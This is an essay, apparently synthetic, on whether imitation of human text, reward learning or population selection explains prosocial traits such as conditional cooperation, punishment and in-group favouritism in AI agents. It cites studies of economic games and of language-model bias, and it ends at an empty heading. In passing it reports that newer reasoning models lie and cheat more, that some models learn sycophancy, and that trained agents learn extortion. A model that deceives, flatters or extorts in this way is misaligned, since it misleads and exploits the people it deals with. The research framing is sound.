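# Imitation, Reward and Population Selection as Sources of Prosocial Behaviour in AI

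## Three ways of training an agent, and the human traits at issue

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, often leaving whoever does it worse off. Examples include giving money away, paying into a shared fund, and spending one's own money to punish a cheat. Psychologists and economists have measured it in people for decades, mostly with simple games played for small stakes, and researchers now put artificial agents through the same games. Some are language models, programs that learn to continue a text from a vast amount of human writing. Others learn by trial and error, using a score as feedback. A third kind are strategies in a simulated population, where successful strategies multiply and the rest die out.

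One line of argument holds that each of these origins should produce a distinct pattern of prosocial behaviour. An agent that imitates human text should pick up the statistical biases of human judgment. An agent that learns from reward should cooperate strategically, with partners who can return the help. Agents that evolve through competition between groups should favour members of their own group. If so, an observer could look at an agent's prosocial profile (whom it helps, how much it gives up to do so and under what conditions) and infer the process behind it. Even if these predictions are true, that inference can fail, because two different processes can produce the same trait.

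### What varies, what earns the score, what carries over

Imitation means training a model to predict data that people produced, chiefly the next word of a text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word the human writer used. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. A training algorithm works out how each of the model's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) contributed to the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The model keeps the shifted weights for the next passage. The penalty measures only how well the model predicted the text, not whether the advice in it was good or whether a generous character in a story ended up better off.

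In outcome-based reinforcement, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. It tries an action, chosen with some randomness, and receives a reward, which is a score that depends on what happens next. The most common methods compare this reward with what the agent usually gets, then make the action more or less likely in future in proportion to the difference. The calculation uses no human examples, so an action that no person would take can still become a habit if it earns more reward than usual.

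In population selection, many agents play against one another and receive payoffs. Those with high payoffs leave copies, some of them slightly altered, while those with low payoffs leave few or none. An agent need not learn anything during its lifetime. In the simplest mathematical version, the replicator equation, a strategy's share x of the population changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy with a high payoff can therefore still disappear if its rivals' payoffs are higher.

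Reward and selection are closely related. For some simple learning rules, the average change in a single learner's action probabilities follows the replicator equation exactly, with actions in place of strategies. The important difference is that in selection whole agents compete, and they can be scored as a group as well as individually.

Current language models go through the first two processes, imitation and then reward. Developers train a base model, which only predicts text, and then post-train it into an assistant or agent using worked examples, human preferences or reward. The boundary between the two processes is blurry because learning from worked examples is still imitation, and a reward based on people's ratings of answers depends on human judgment. Reward from a checkable result, such as a program that passes its tests or points won in a game, is easier to distinguish from imitation.

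Selection acts on language models mainly from outside. Developers train several versions of a model and release one, though they do not normally breed a model from thousands of competing parents. Customers switch from one model to another. People copy prompts that work, and search programs generate variants of a prompt and keep the best. Experimenters can also have models write strategies for a game, then discard the losing strategies and give the winning ones to the next round of players. When prompts or strategies are selected in these ways, the text evolves while the weights stay fixed, so the weights retain the effects of imitation and reward.

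### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. The game measures giving when repayment is impossible.

The public goods game adds a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. *The determinants of trust* describes a version from a survey in six OECD countries, in which four players receive 10 units each and choose how much to put into a joint project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each player ends with 16 units if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But each unit a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so someone who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 22,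 and someone who contributes everything while the others contribute nothing ends with 4.

The prisoner's dilemma reduces this to two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a one-shot game, where the players meet only once, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. People often cooperate anyway. *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found an average cooperation rate of 47% across 130 one-shot experiments. In the repeated game, the same two players meet again and can respond to earlier rounds, so a defection that earns two extra points now may lead the partner to stop cooperating later. Taking turns exploiting each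 other is no better than cooperating, because the pair earns 5 points in a round when one exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate.

People's willingness to cooperate depends on the game's payoffs. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had 138 people play eight versions of the game in which the second player chooses after seeing the first player's move. They varied the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the damage this does to the cooperator, both as fractions of the payoff from mutual cooperation. People were less willing to return cooperation when the gain was larger and more willing when the damage was larger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 67% and the damage 100%, both slightly above the highest values in the experiment (60% and 96%). Human cooperation rates from a version with a smaller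 gain and less damage are therefore a poor benchmark for an artificial agent playing with these payoffs.

### Five human traits

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing from those who do not. Experimenters usually measure it by asking each player of a public goods game how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications of this design with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, with a mean of 62% of participants. Free riding, meaning zero contribution whatever the others do, was also frequent, and people who give generously regardless of the others were very rare. This trait has the firmest numbers of the five, but people show it less consistently than the label suggests. Across the eight games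 that Gächter and colleagues ran, only 13% of participants returned cooperation every time and another 13% free-rode every time, while most switched as the payoffs changed.

Costly punishment is paying to make someone else worse off for breaking a norm of cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses three forms of it: the ultimatum game, in which a player can refuse a stingy offer and leave both sides with nothing, a game in which the victim pays to fine the offender, and one in which an uninvolved third party does. The standard human evidence comes from the public goods game with an added punishment stage, which Fehr and Gächter introduced in 2000 and 2002. In the 2002 experiment, more than four in five participants punished at least once, even though they never met the same groupmates again. Balliet and Van Lange later reviewed 83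 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that the chance to punish raises contributions more in societies where people generally trust one another. There is therefore no single human level of punishment, or of its benefits, to compare an agent with.

Favouritism in minimal groups is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better when only an arbitrary label defines the group. An experimenter sorts strangers by something like a coin toss and asks them to divide money between two anonymous people, one from each group. People tend to give more to the person who shares their label, even though the groups have no shared history or quarrel. In pooled results from many kinds of cooperation experiments, with both artificial and natural groups, the gap in favour of the in-group is d = 0.32. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages in units of the standard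 deviation; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.) The gap is 0.19 in games like the dictator game and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on what the other does.

The minimal-group effect also varies with the experimental set-up. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments since 1970 and listed priming norms among the influences with the strongest support. It was still unclear how widely the effect holds across cultures, and this was a main question of a planned multi-country study, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*.

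Favouring insiders differs from attacking outsiders. In the pooled experiments, people discriminated by being nicer to their own group and showed little sign of wanting to harm the other. Parochial altruism combines costly help for one's own group with hostility to others. In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) judge the evidence for the assumptions behind its evolutionary theory to be mixed. They introduce a study by Corr and colleagues in which general prosociality did not predict in-group favouritism, and different personality traits predicted each. If general prosociality and in-group favouritism are separate in people, they may well be separate in machines, and a test of one would then reveal little about the other.

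The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a statistical group with the same need. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a university five dollars to complete a survey, then handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. People who saw a photograph and short description of one little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read figures about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Telling people about the effect beforehand reduced gifts to the girl to $1.36 and barely changed gifts to the statistical victims.

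This famous result has held up badly. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, in which the effect explained essentially none of the variation in giving (a share of .000, with a 95% interval up to .003). Pooling 41 effects from 22 experiments gives a correlation of .05, which falls to about .002 after correcting for publication bias. So the effect in people is probably close to zero, at least in written appeals of this kind. A language model that gives far more to the little girl would be behaving more as psychology textbooks describe than as people actually do.

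Omission bias is judging a harmful action worse than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) used a scenario from a 1991 study in which a tennis player knows that an opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing; in another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player keeps quiet. The opponent falls ill either way. The 313 participants each saw only one version, and they rated the recommendation as more immoral than the silence (d = 0.45 to 0.47). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, reports a similar effect of 0.45, but with a wide interval (0.14 to 0.77), some indication of publication bias, and weaker effects on decisions than on moral judgments. Whether this is a bias is disputed, because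 many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Participants in the 2020 study also thought the player who recommended the dressing intended the harm more, which could explain part of the difference.

### Dispositions and motives

All these measurements record dispositions, which are regular patterns in what someone does, given a partner, a set of payoffs and a history. Dispositions are a poor guide to motives, which are what the person is trying to achieve. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a simple test of whether conditional cooperation reflects a taste for fairness, as economists long believed. Its 845 participants filled in the contribution schedule twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that contributed at random and earned nothing. Of these participants, 76% cooperated conditionally with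 humans and 69% did so with computers. Only 7% matched the humans and gave the computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) tested why people give more when their groupmates give more. They changed where the groupmates' contributions came from in stages, ruling out first kindness, then conformity and finally a dislike of unequal earnings as explanations. In the last stage, participants responded to random numbers that had no bearing on anyone's contribution, and they still gave more when the numbers were higher. The researchers attributed at least 40% of conditional cooperation to residual factors such as confusion, most of the rest to dislike of inequality, and almost none to repaying kindness.

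The predictions about artificial agents concern dispositions, so they can be tested without settling whether a language model wants anything. This also limits what a match with human behaviour can show, because an agent may follow the same pattern as humans for a reason that stops applying when the payoffs or the partner change.

### The predictions

| Route | Predicted profile | What would count against it |
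| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | The biases of human moral judgment, such as omission bias, at about human strength | Base models that lack the biases people reliably show, or show them reversed or many times stronger |
| Outcome-based reinforcement | Strategic conditional cooperation: cooperation with partners who can return it, defection in one-shot games | Agents trained on their own payoff that cooperate just as much in one-shot games, or that keep defecting in repeated games where cooperation would earn more |
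| Population selection among groups | In-group favouritism, possibly with out-group hostility | Populations that evolve under competition between groups and treat outsiders as well as insiders |

An observation in the last column counts against the claim that a process produces a trait. The claim that a process can be inferred from a trait is easier to refute, because the trait only has to appear where the process never ran. Examples would be in-group favouritism in a population whose groups never compete, or a base model that cooperates conditionally because the people in its training text do.

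The table has no row for costly punishment because all three ways of training could produce it. An imitator could copy it from people, a reward learner could use it when it makes partners behave better later, and competition between groups could favour groups that police their members. Punishing a stranger one will never meet again helps more in telling them apart, because an agent trained only on its own payoff gains nothing from it.

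## The case that imitation copies human biases

The argument starts from the penalty −log p. Suppose that many human texts describe someone dividing a bonus between a member of their own group and an outsider. The insider gets more in 60% of them, and the two get equal shares in the other 40%. A model that gives probability q to the insider getting more incurs a penalty of −log q in the first case and −log(1 − q) in the second, so its average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which means q = 0.6. The penalty there is 0.673, against 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. A model therefore scores worse if its probabilities favour the insider either less or more than the texts do.

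The same holds for any number of possible continuations. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the standard result that this loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. That distance is zero only when the two match.

The formula doesn't depend on why people wrote what they wrote. Some may have favoured the insider because insiders return favours, others from habit, and others because stories usually go that way. Training pushes q towards 0.6 in every case, so a model learns a bias that appears in the text whether or not the bias ever served a purpose.

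Real models only approximate this ideal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a base model would need prohibitively large amounts of data to match its training distribution exactly. The paper proves a weaker result. If a model gives its likelier outputs too much or too little probability overall, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the error. Most contexts also occur only once in the data, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the loss does not fully determine how. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes a further problem with long outputs. In training, the model adds one word at a time to human text, but in use it continues its own text, and errors accumulate. The argument is therefore strongest for short answers to familiar kinds of question.

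### Does the text cause the behaviour?

The most direct way to test whether models pick up tendencies from their training text is to change the text and train again. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with writing about AI. It found that discussion of misaligned AIs in the training data could make the finished model less aligned, while adding synthetic examples of AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations made it more aligned. This supports the mechanism, but the study tested the effect of text about AI behaviour, not the copying of human biases.

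In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of worked instructions and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. This is good evidence that biases depend on the base model, but weaker evidence that they come from its training text, because the two bases also differ in design and size.

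OLMo's scores on three biases fit the argument badly. Itzhak and colleagues tabulate these biases before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is the full human-like bias and −1 is its reverse. The base model scored 0.00, 0.04 and 0.00, and after its original fine-tuning it scored −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53. They infer that fine-tuning brings out a latent bias. But a model that imitates people should show a bias as soon as it can predict biased text, and two of the three biases were reversed after fine-tuning. A base model may also score near zero because it handles the question format poorly.

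Some biases seem to start in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that most base models rarely follow cues such as a user's stated opinion, and that the habit comes largely from later tuning. A bias in a finished assistant therefore may not come from imitating human text.

### What a perfect imitator would do

An imitator should show human biases even when it has nothing at stake. A person who lets harm happen may escape the blame that falls on someone who causes it. A model answering a questionnaire faces no blame, but if people's writing condemns causing harm more than allowing it, the model's answers should too. Similarly, if people's writing favours members of their own groups, the model should favour those members even though it doesn't belong to the groups.

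The bias should also change with the persona and wording of the prompt, because the model learns a separate frequency for each context. A prompt that introduces the speaker as a union organiser draws on different text from one that introduces a banker. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered 500 survey questions with and without hints about the asker's politics, and their answers shifted with the hints. The argument predicts this shift, but sycophancy from post-training would also produce it, so the result does little to separate the two explanations. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that choices stayed largely the same across prompt wordings and were closer to optimal choices than to human ones, which counts against the prediction.

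Finally, an imitator should track what people write more closely than what they do, since the training data contain only the writing.

### How sampling can exaggerate a bias

A model that copies human frequencies exactly can still act with a stronger bias than people do, because its behaviour also depends on how a program picks words from its probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the model in the example favours the insider 60% of the time, as people do. At T = 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, and the share rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If the program always picks the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding, the share is 100%.

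*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) explains that a model trained on experts who make occasional mistakes can outperform them when sampled at low temperature, because picking the most likely answer works like taking a vote among the experts. This holds only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. A bias the experts share is a correlated error, so the vote keeps it even as it removes their independent mistakes.

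Sampling does not always exaggerate a bias, however, because it acts on words rather than opinions. For example, the 60% who favour the insider might use six wordings, each with a different first word and a probability of 0.1, while the other 40% all write "equally". The insider's share then falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.16), or 27%, at T = 0.5, and to zero under greedy decoding.

Measured effects can be much smaller than the formula gives. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote stories with female protagonists 78.6% of the time at T = 1. From that figure, the formula gives 93% at T = 0.5. The actual figure was 80.5%, even with a second setting that discards unlikely words, and greedy decoding gave 81.7%. The prompt or the opening words had probably already settled the protagonist's sex in most stories, so lowering the temperature had little effect.

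A high temperature does not always undo an exaggeration either. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o still favoured the digit 7 at a temperature of 1.5, so the probabilities themselves were skewed. GPT-4o has been through post-training, which can pull probabilities away from the frequencies in text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The cleanest test of imitation would be to read the probabilities directly from a base model, without sampling.

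### Who holds the view

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasts behaviour absorbed from human text with behaviour learned from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes training on text as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in the data is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, without any desire to imitate. On Byrnes's account, people copy others only when they want to, and that desire comes from reward. A teenager takes up skateboarding if someone they admire does it and avoids it if someone they despise does. An agent with no social drives that watches a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream but does not become inclined to queue.

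Byrnes claims that kindness in human text is seldom the first step of a ruthless scheme, so a model that copies kindness from text mostly stays kind when circumstances change. Kindness learned purely from reward should last only as long as it earns reward, unless the designers build something like human social instincts into the reward.

Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation and illustrates this with guessed numbers. A model might produce a hard mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reward for correct answers. Training on text doubles the probability about 156 times, and the two later stages together double it about eight times.

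That argument is good for abilities but carries over poorly to dispositions. Cooperation and defection are both common in stories, so a base model already gives each a substantial probability. Raising the probability of cooperation from 60% to 95% multiplies its odds by less than 13, which is under four doublings. So even on Byrnes's numbers, later reward could decide whom a model helps while adding almost nothing to its ability to help. Byrnes does expect text to have less influence as developers use more reward, and cites reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more.

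Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reach a similar view of language models from a theory of human conduct. They model a person as answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? A network trained to predict text supplies the answers, and the last one becomes the action. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model produces this favour to Bob without calculating what it is worth.

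The theory suits the argument about bias because it treats the content of norms as largely arbitrary. A community can enforce a rule that has no material benefit, and its members will complete the pattern anyway. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, add that a model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different unspoken norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. They also describe research on Hadza bow makers, who make effective hunting bows without understanding some of the design trade-offs. The bow makers mostly justified their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way.

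Byrnes agrees with Leibo and colleagues about what training on text does, but not about how people produce behaviour. Leibo and colleagues think people and language models produce it in roughly the same way, so a model could acquire something like the process behind human norms. Byrnes thinks the human process runs on reward, so a model acquires only the output. The difference matters most in situations unlike any in the training text, where a model that copies the output might not do what a person would.

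### Text also contains strategy

The main difficulty for the argument is that people write about much more than their biases. They describe returning favours, dropping friends who never pay and bluffing in negotiations, and textbooks set out the best strategies for repeated games. A model that predicts such text will learn conditional cooperation without receiving a payoff.

Leibo and colleagues accept this and argue that goal-seeking is itself a script that people learn. If the prompt contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits and a request for the most effective action, a model trained on business writing will continue with profitable actions. The same method works for any game if the model is strong enough to find the best move. They conclude that pattern completion can reproduce whatever theories of reward explain, and they prefer it because it is simpler.

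The reply keeps imitation viable as an explanation but makes it less useful for prediction, since reciprocity in a language model could come from text as easily as from reward. Imitation still predicts that a model will act strategically where people would write strategically, and will follow other habits when the prompt suggests a different kind of scene. An agent trained on its own payoff has no such reason to change its play when the experimenter renames the game but keeps the payoffs the same.

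### Text is not behaviour

People also write more nobly than they act. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and 20 chances to spend up to £1 sparing a stranger from a painful electric shock. The shocks were staged, but the participants believed they were real. Any money left could be multiplied to as much as £200. Participants kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Part of the gap comes from the format, since the written version was close to a single all-or-nothing choice. Giving people more detail about the situation also brought their hypothetical answers closer to real behaviour.

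The researchers also asked 88 other people to predict the difference, and 74% expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real. So people can be too generous when describing others as well as themselves, and a model trained on both kinds of description would look kinder than people are.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found a comparable gap in choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of highest expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions matched neither expected value nor people's choices well. When GPT-4o instead inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of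 human judges, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may contribute to the model's assumption of rationality, because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication. Their experiments do not test this explanation, and all the models had been through post-training.

A defender of the imitation argument can say that the argument predicts this gap. The right benchmark for an imitator is human writing, so comparing a model only with human behaviour may make faithful copying look like a failure to copy. Writing also doesn't always make people look good. Crime reports, complaints and novels contain plenty of cruelty, and Byrnes notes that fiction makes up a lot of the training data. Whether a model looks kinder or nastier than people should depend on the kind of text its prompt resembles.

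This defence could make the imitation account untestable, because any mismatch between a model and human behaviour could be attributed to the training text. To avoid this, an experimenter has to measure how often the bias appears in relevant text before testing the model, and then check whether the model matches the text rather than human behaviour where the two differ. The identifiable victim effect is a promising test case because written accounts make it seem much stronger than it is.

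## The case that reward selects conditional cooperation

A learner trained only on its own payoff has no human writing to copy. It will keep cooperating only if cooperation earns it more than defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this requires partners who respond to its earlier moves.

### When cooperation pays

The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Let δ be the chance that the same two players meet for another round. A partner playing "grim trigger" cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Cooperating with this partner earns 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

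Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A partner can therefore defect in one round, cooperate in the next while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then repeat the cycle. Those two rounds earn the partner 5 and 0, where steady cooperation would have earned 3 and 3. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 3 points a round later, so it brings no net gain when 3δ ≥ 2, which puts the threshold for tit-for-tat at (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or about 0.67. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the expected length is at least two rounds, while tit-for-tat needs at least three.

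### Why a learner may never get there

Both thresholds assume a partner who already retaliates. Suppose instead that some partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, and that δ is 0.9, which gives ten expected rounds. The expected totals are:

| Own strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

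If a share p of partners play tit-for-tat, reciprocity earns more when 30p + 9(1 − p) exceeds 14p + 10(1 − p). That simplifies to 16p > 1 − p, so p must be more than 1/17, or about 6%.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formula for the minimum share of partners who play grim trigger, (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)). Here g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. The formula also gives 1/17, because grim trigger and tit-for-tat play identically against these two kinds of partner. The share is 1/5 in games of four expected rounds and 1/37 in games of twenty.

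One in 17 is a small share, but the calculation doesn't explain where the first few reciprocators come from. A lone reciprocator among constant defectors earns 9, while everyone else earns 10.

Two learners that start from scratch together have no retaliation to learn from, because at first both choose more or less at random and neither responds to the other's earlier moves. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, defecting earns 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so both learners shift towards defection. After that, a learner that tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1, and its partner has not learned to respond to it.

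### Learners that treat each other as fixed

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) describes an early test of this with Q-learning, which estimates the total future payoff of each action in each situation. All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. They had difficulty against another Q-learner, because that partner kept changing as it learned. The learners that did best remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

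*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) attributes the problem to how such agents update their policies, meaning the probabilities with which they pick each action in each situation. At each step, an independent learner works out how a small change in its own policy would change its payoff if its partner's policy stayed fixed. In the infinitely repeated game, agents that started from random policies learned to defect with high probability. They did so even when the researchers gave them the exact effect of each change, so noisy estimates were not the cause.

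Their alternative, LOLA, has a learner evaluate its policy as if the partner had already taken its next learning step. An ordinary learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected payoff given the two policies θ¹ and θ². A LOLA learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the partner's next policy update. Since Δθ² depends on θ¹, the learner can gain by making defection unprofitable for the partner, which then learns to cooperate. Two LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat.

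A LOLA learner still maximises only its own payoff, so the independent learners fail to cooperate because they assume a fixed partner, not because they are self-interested. The basic version of LOLA needs access to the partner's policy, but Foerster and colleagues built another version that infers it from the partner's moves.

Independent learners sometimes cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues had pairs of Q-learners play twelve versions of the repeated game, with four values of δ and three rewards for mutual cooperation, and ran each version 1,000 times. The learners never cooperated in the one version where grim trigger could not sustain cooperation. In the other versions, they generally cooperated more as δ and the reward rose, as people do, though under the main settings the average cooperation rate never passed 60%.

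However, a profitable cooperative equilibrium did not ensure that the algorithms cooperated. In one version, δ was 0.75, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.40, yet the algorithms cooperated 58 to 59 percentage points less often than people. The formula above gives a minimum share of reciprocators of 27% for that version, so reciprocating was risky for a learner that might meet a defector.

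The algorithms' conditions for cooperating also differed from people's. In four versions with high δ, strategies in the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families accounted for 83% to 95% of human play, but the algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. When the reward for cooperation was high, many learned to cooperate only after a round in which both players had defected. This strategy is conditional, but it does not reciprocate cooperation, so a pair of algorithms using it alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

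*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can escape constant defection if their initial estimates of the value of cooperating are optimistic enough. The learners end up playing win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy of cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the last round. In the proof, both players share one table of estimates, so they change strategy together and neither has to start cooperating alone.

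The proof can't apply to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A learner that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 points immediately, then loses 2 in a single round of mutual defection. This punishment deters defection only if the learner values future points more than present ones. In Bertrand and colleagues' terms, the discount factor, which is always below 1, would have to exceed (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.

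### Partners who differ

Varying the partners is a more promising approach. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the current game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The learners ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers removed the simple strategies, or revealed the partner's identity at the start, the learners ended up defecting against each other.

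Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against random strategies, and it learned to work out what its partner was doing during a game and adapt. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the extorter the larger share of the payoff. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its partner's identity has less need to adapt during the game, so its partner has less to exploit and the process doesn't start.

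So each agent learned to cooperate because it and its partner could exploit each other. Each was trying to earn more for itself, which fits the prediction about reward well. The result also depended heavily on the training partners, since the same algorithm and payoffs produced cooperation in one set-up and defection in another. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) pursues the same goal by having agents model their opponents, without changing their rewards or letting them choose partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained independently on their own payoffs also become greedy.

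### What a successful learner should look like

An agent that has learned to cooperate because cooperation earns more reward should change its behaviour when that stops being true. It should cooperate less as the chance of another round falls, and it should defect in a round it knows to be the last. Against tit-for-tat in a game of exactly ten rounds, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. If both players reason this way, the ninth round becomes the last one in which cooperation could matter, and the same reasoning then applies to it and to each earlier round in turn.

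Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, observed this end effect in a five-turn trust game. On each turn an investor receives ten coins and passes some to a trustee, who gets three times that number and decides how many to return. Most of their reward-trained agents learned to keep the coins on the last turn, when the investor could no longer respond. A substantial minority of the agents, and of the 198 people who played, did not.

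An agent may cooperate in the last round because it can't tell that the game is ending, so last-round cooperation isn't always a sign of kindness. Weis and colleagues used games of exactly 100 rounds, a length they chose because their small networks would treat it as practically endless.

The agent should also exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Defecting against such a partner for ten rounds earns 50 points, while cooperating earns 30. The agent has to defect once to find out whether a partner retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, it loses one point if it cooperates in the next round, since it earns 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. Against grim trigger, it earns 2 fewer points in every later round. An agent trained mostly with forgiving partners should therefore test new partners more often than one trained with unforgiving partners.

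Reputation can sustain cooperation even when an agent never meets the same partner twice. Defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 2 points, but it loses 2 points with each later partner who hears about the defection and defects in response, because mutual defection gives 1 point instead of 3. The agent therefore earns more by cooperating with a stranger if it expects more than one such partner, and by defecting if no later partner will find out.

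Real learners may respond to reputation much more weakly than this. In Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, the learners in each population of 16 saw one another's last moves before choosing whom to play, which gave them a reason to look cooperative. Learners rewarded only with their own payoff still mostly defected in most populations, cooperating only slightly more than the 5% that random exploration would produce.

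The prediction is clearest in anonymous one-shot games, where the agent should give nothing in the dictator game, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and never pay to punish a stranger.

### Habits carried over from repeated play

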